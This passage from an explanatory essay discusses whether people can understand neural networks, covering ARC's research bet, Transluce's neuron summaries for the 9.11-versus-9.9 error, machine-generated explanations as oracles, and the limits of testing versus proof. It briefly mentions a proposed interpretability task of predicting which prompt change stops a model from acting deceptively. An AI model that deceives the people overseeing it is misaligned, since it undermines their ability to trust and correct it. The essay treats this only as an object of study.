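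Being able to steer a network is weak evidence that people can read it, because steering doesn't require knowing the mechanism. Some of the DeepMind team's proposed tasks test understanding better, such as predicting which small change to a prompt will stop a model from acting deceptively.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) renewed a more ambitious bet in 2026. Paul Christiano, its returning executive director, divides the bet into two claims in *Returning to ARC*. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it, which he gives less than a 50% chance of being true. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

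Christiano bases the first claim on the historical record of mathematics and physics. If simulated billiard balls unexpectedly gather on one side of a table, researchers can eventually analyse the motion well enough to predict this. They can't yet do the same for language models. For example, they can measure what fraction of randomly generated maths problems GPT-5.6 solves, but they can't derive it from the model's weights. Christiano thinks these models are only quantitatively more complex than other computations. But the historical record may be misleading, because it consists mostly of phenomena that people could themselves notice and describe.

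For the second claim, he points out that people have explained by hand thousands of phenomena that they found by hand, and he hopes that gradient descent can likewise explain what it finds. Hardness results suggest that this can't work for every network, and the 432-parameter network in ARC's AlgZoo collection shows how hard it is even for a small trained one. Unlike the DeepMind team, ARC still wants explanations good enough to predict how a model will behave in new situations, but it doesn't require that people can read them.

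### Letting machines do the reading

AI systems already help people read networks. Eliezer Yudkowsky describes an example in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, from If Anyone Builds It. In 2024, language models often said that 9.11 was bigger than 9.9. Researchers at Transluce had collected text that strongly activated each neuron in a small Llama model and trained another AI to summarise it in English. When Llama gave the wrong answer, the summaries linked some of its strongest activations to dates, the September 11 attacks and Bible verses. As a date or a verse, 9.11 comes after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed these activations, Llama answered correctly.

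A machine wrote the summaries, but a person can follow the whole explanation, and the intervention tested it. Yudkowsky was impressed, but noted that a similar mistake in a five-line program would have been trivial to fix. He compared Llama with Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue's engineers could have explained exactly what every number in it meant, which is far more than knowing roughly what millions of activations relate to.

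In a harder case, no person could follow the explanation, however good the summaries. Lillicrap and Kording suggest that a superhuman AI might understand a network that people never could. People could then ask the AI, for example, whether a diagnostic model would fail in a new hospital.

An oracle, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi write, makes predictions without giving reasons, so people can believe it only on outside grounds, such as its track record. Someone who accepts a machine's explanation because its earlier explanations turned out well has replaced one oracle with another.

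It helps if people can check the machine's claims. Suppose it predicts a model's answers and makes no mistakes in 300 random tests. If its error rate were 1% or more, this would happen less than 5% of the time. Ruling out an error rate of one in a million with the same confidence takes about 3 million tests without a mistake. Tests on ordinary inputs also give little evidence about unusual ones.

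A proof can cover every case. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any flat map, by checking well over a thousand configurations. Mathematicians can understand why those configurations are sufficient, and can check the program, without working through each one. Similarly, people could know what a proof about a neural network guarantees and why they should believe it, without knowing how the network does its task. ARC's estimates are not proofs, so people would also have to trust the estimation method.

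### Disagreements about facts and about standards

Some of these disagreements are about what counts as understanding, so they would remain even if everyone had the same data. Suppose researchers listed every heuristic that a language model uses for addition, with its weight, and the list predicted all of the model's mistakes. A pessimist could say the list's length proves that the model has no readable description, while an optimist could call the list a complete explanation.

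Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that the field needs philosophy as a lasting partner in clarifying its concepts. This would help with disagreements about standards, but others need experiments or proofs:

| Question | What would settle it |
|---|---|
| How fast do errors fall as a description gets longer? | Better descriptions of large models, and proofs that no shorter ones exist |
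| How strongly do a model's parts interact? | Interventions on many combinations of parts |
| Is explaining a network much harder than training it? | Attempts on networks of increasing size |
| Do networks use concepts that people can't learn? | Attempts to teach them, once people agree on what counts as learning one |
| Does a person have to be able to follow the explanation? | A choice of standard |
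| Is partial understanding enough? | A choice of purpose, then a test of whether it serves that purpose |

The third question may get a partial answer soon. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says that if ARC's approach fails, its researchers have a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months. Such a failure would be evidence against their way of searching for explanations, but much weaker evidence that no explanations exist.
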